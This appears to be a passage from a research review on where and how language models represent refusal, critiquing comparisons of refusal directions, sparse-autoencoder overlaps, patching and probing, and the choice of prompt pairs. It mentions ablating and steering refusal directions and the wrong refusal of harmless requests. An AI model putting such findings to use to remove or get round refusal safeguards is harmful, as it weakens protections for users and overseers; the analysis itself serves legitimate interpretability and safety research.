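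The study doesn't show whether different refusals share a location, because it compared all 11 directions at only one layer and token position per model. For Gemma, this was layer 20, at the position just before the reply. For Llama, the researchers steered with a direction from layer 16 and ablated one from layer 12, taken at a different token. Directions that differ at one layer and position could still come from the same layers, or from different ones.

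The sparse autoencoders cover more layers but don't help much. At layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features that most distinguished each of 11 types of refusal from harmless requests. At each layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, so the overlap does not single out any of the three layers. The overlap may also be inflated, because a sparse autoencoder activates few features at any one token, and the lower parts of the lists may consist of features that hardly respond to either kind of prompt.

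Patching every layer separately for each type of refusal would directly test whether different types depend on different layers. If refusals of bomb requests depended on layer 12 and refusals of vague questions on layer 20, a ranking averaged over both types would place both layers high, although neither matters for every refusal.

### Choosing the comparison prompts

Comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers cannot separate harm from refusal, because the prompts differ in both. Joad and colleagues therefore also collected harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

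Suppose the stream had one coordinate for harm and one for refusal. The usual comparison would give the direction (1, 1). Comparing refused with answered prompts only among harmful requests, or only among harmless ones, would give (0, 1). The directions from these two comparisons would have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and 0.71 with the usual one.

The measured similarities are much lower. The direction from harmful requests has a similarity of 0.47 with the usual direction, while the one from harmless requests has only 0.10. Their similarity with each other is 0.28. Wrongly refusing a harmless request may therefore involve a largely different process from refusing a harmful one. The direction from wrongly refused harmless requests was also less stable, so its low similarities are partly noise.

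Comparisons between harmful and harmless prompts need a separate control for wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared such prompts with and without alarming words, and found that refusal depended mostly on whether the request was harmful and less on the words. The words could still mislead a Jacobian comparison, because a few layers might respond strongly to vocabulary. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies their effect directly, using a direction computed from matched harmful and neutral words instead of whole requests.

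Both Prosvirnin et al. and Mosafer controlled for vocabulary with harmless prompts that sound harmful, but each study took its harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which may differ in length or style. Mosafer also scored the lens readings with random words, which should give a separation of 0.5 and came close to it in most models. In the 360-million-parameter chat model, however, the separation was 0.627 with random words and only 0.452 with safety words, so the prompts evidently differ in ways that have little to do with danger.

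Prompt format could also account for some of the difference between base and chat models. Mosafer gave the chat models prompts in their usual chat format but gave the base models plain text, so the last token was a marker for the chat models and the end of the request for the base models. Running both models on both formats would show how much of the difference, if any, comes from the format.

### Patching and probing

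Activation patching and probing depend just as much on the choice of prompts. In the relay network, which multiplies topic by intent, patching in the topic from a harmless prompt about cakes stops the refusal. Patching it in from a harmless prompt that asks how bomb disposal works changes nothing, because the two prompts share a topic. Both results are correct, but each applies to only one kind of prompt pair.

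Averaging can hide differences here too. A layer with a patching effect of 0.9 on half of the pairs and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.45, the same as a layer with an effect of 0.45 on every pair. If an attention head promotes refusal on some pairs and opposes it equally on others, its effects average to zero, much like the two Jacobians for "kill". This is a practical concern, because Nguyen and colleagues' component rankings for two of their Gemma models changed considerably when they resampled the prompts.

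A probe can fail when the prompts change because it may have learned something specific to its training set. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studied how models respond to encoded requests. It tried to use a transferred probe to tell whether encoding damaged a model's recognition of harm or only its use of that recognition, but withdrew the result and reported only how the models behaved.

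Patching has one practical advantage over an averaged Jacobian. It gives a single number for each pair and layer, so researchers can inspect the whole distribution before averaging and see whether a layer matters on every pair or only on some. The product of the refusal score's gradient and the difference between two prompts has the same advantage. An averaged Jacobian combines the prompts before anyone measures a refusal direction with it. Researchers could compute separate averages for refused and answered requests, but this takes a lot of compute. Computing a lens from 100 texts for a model with 9 billion parameters took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one GPU.
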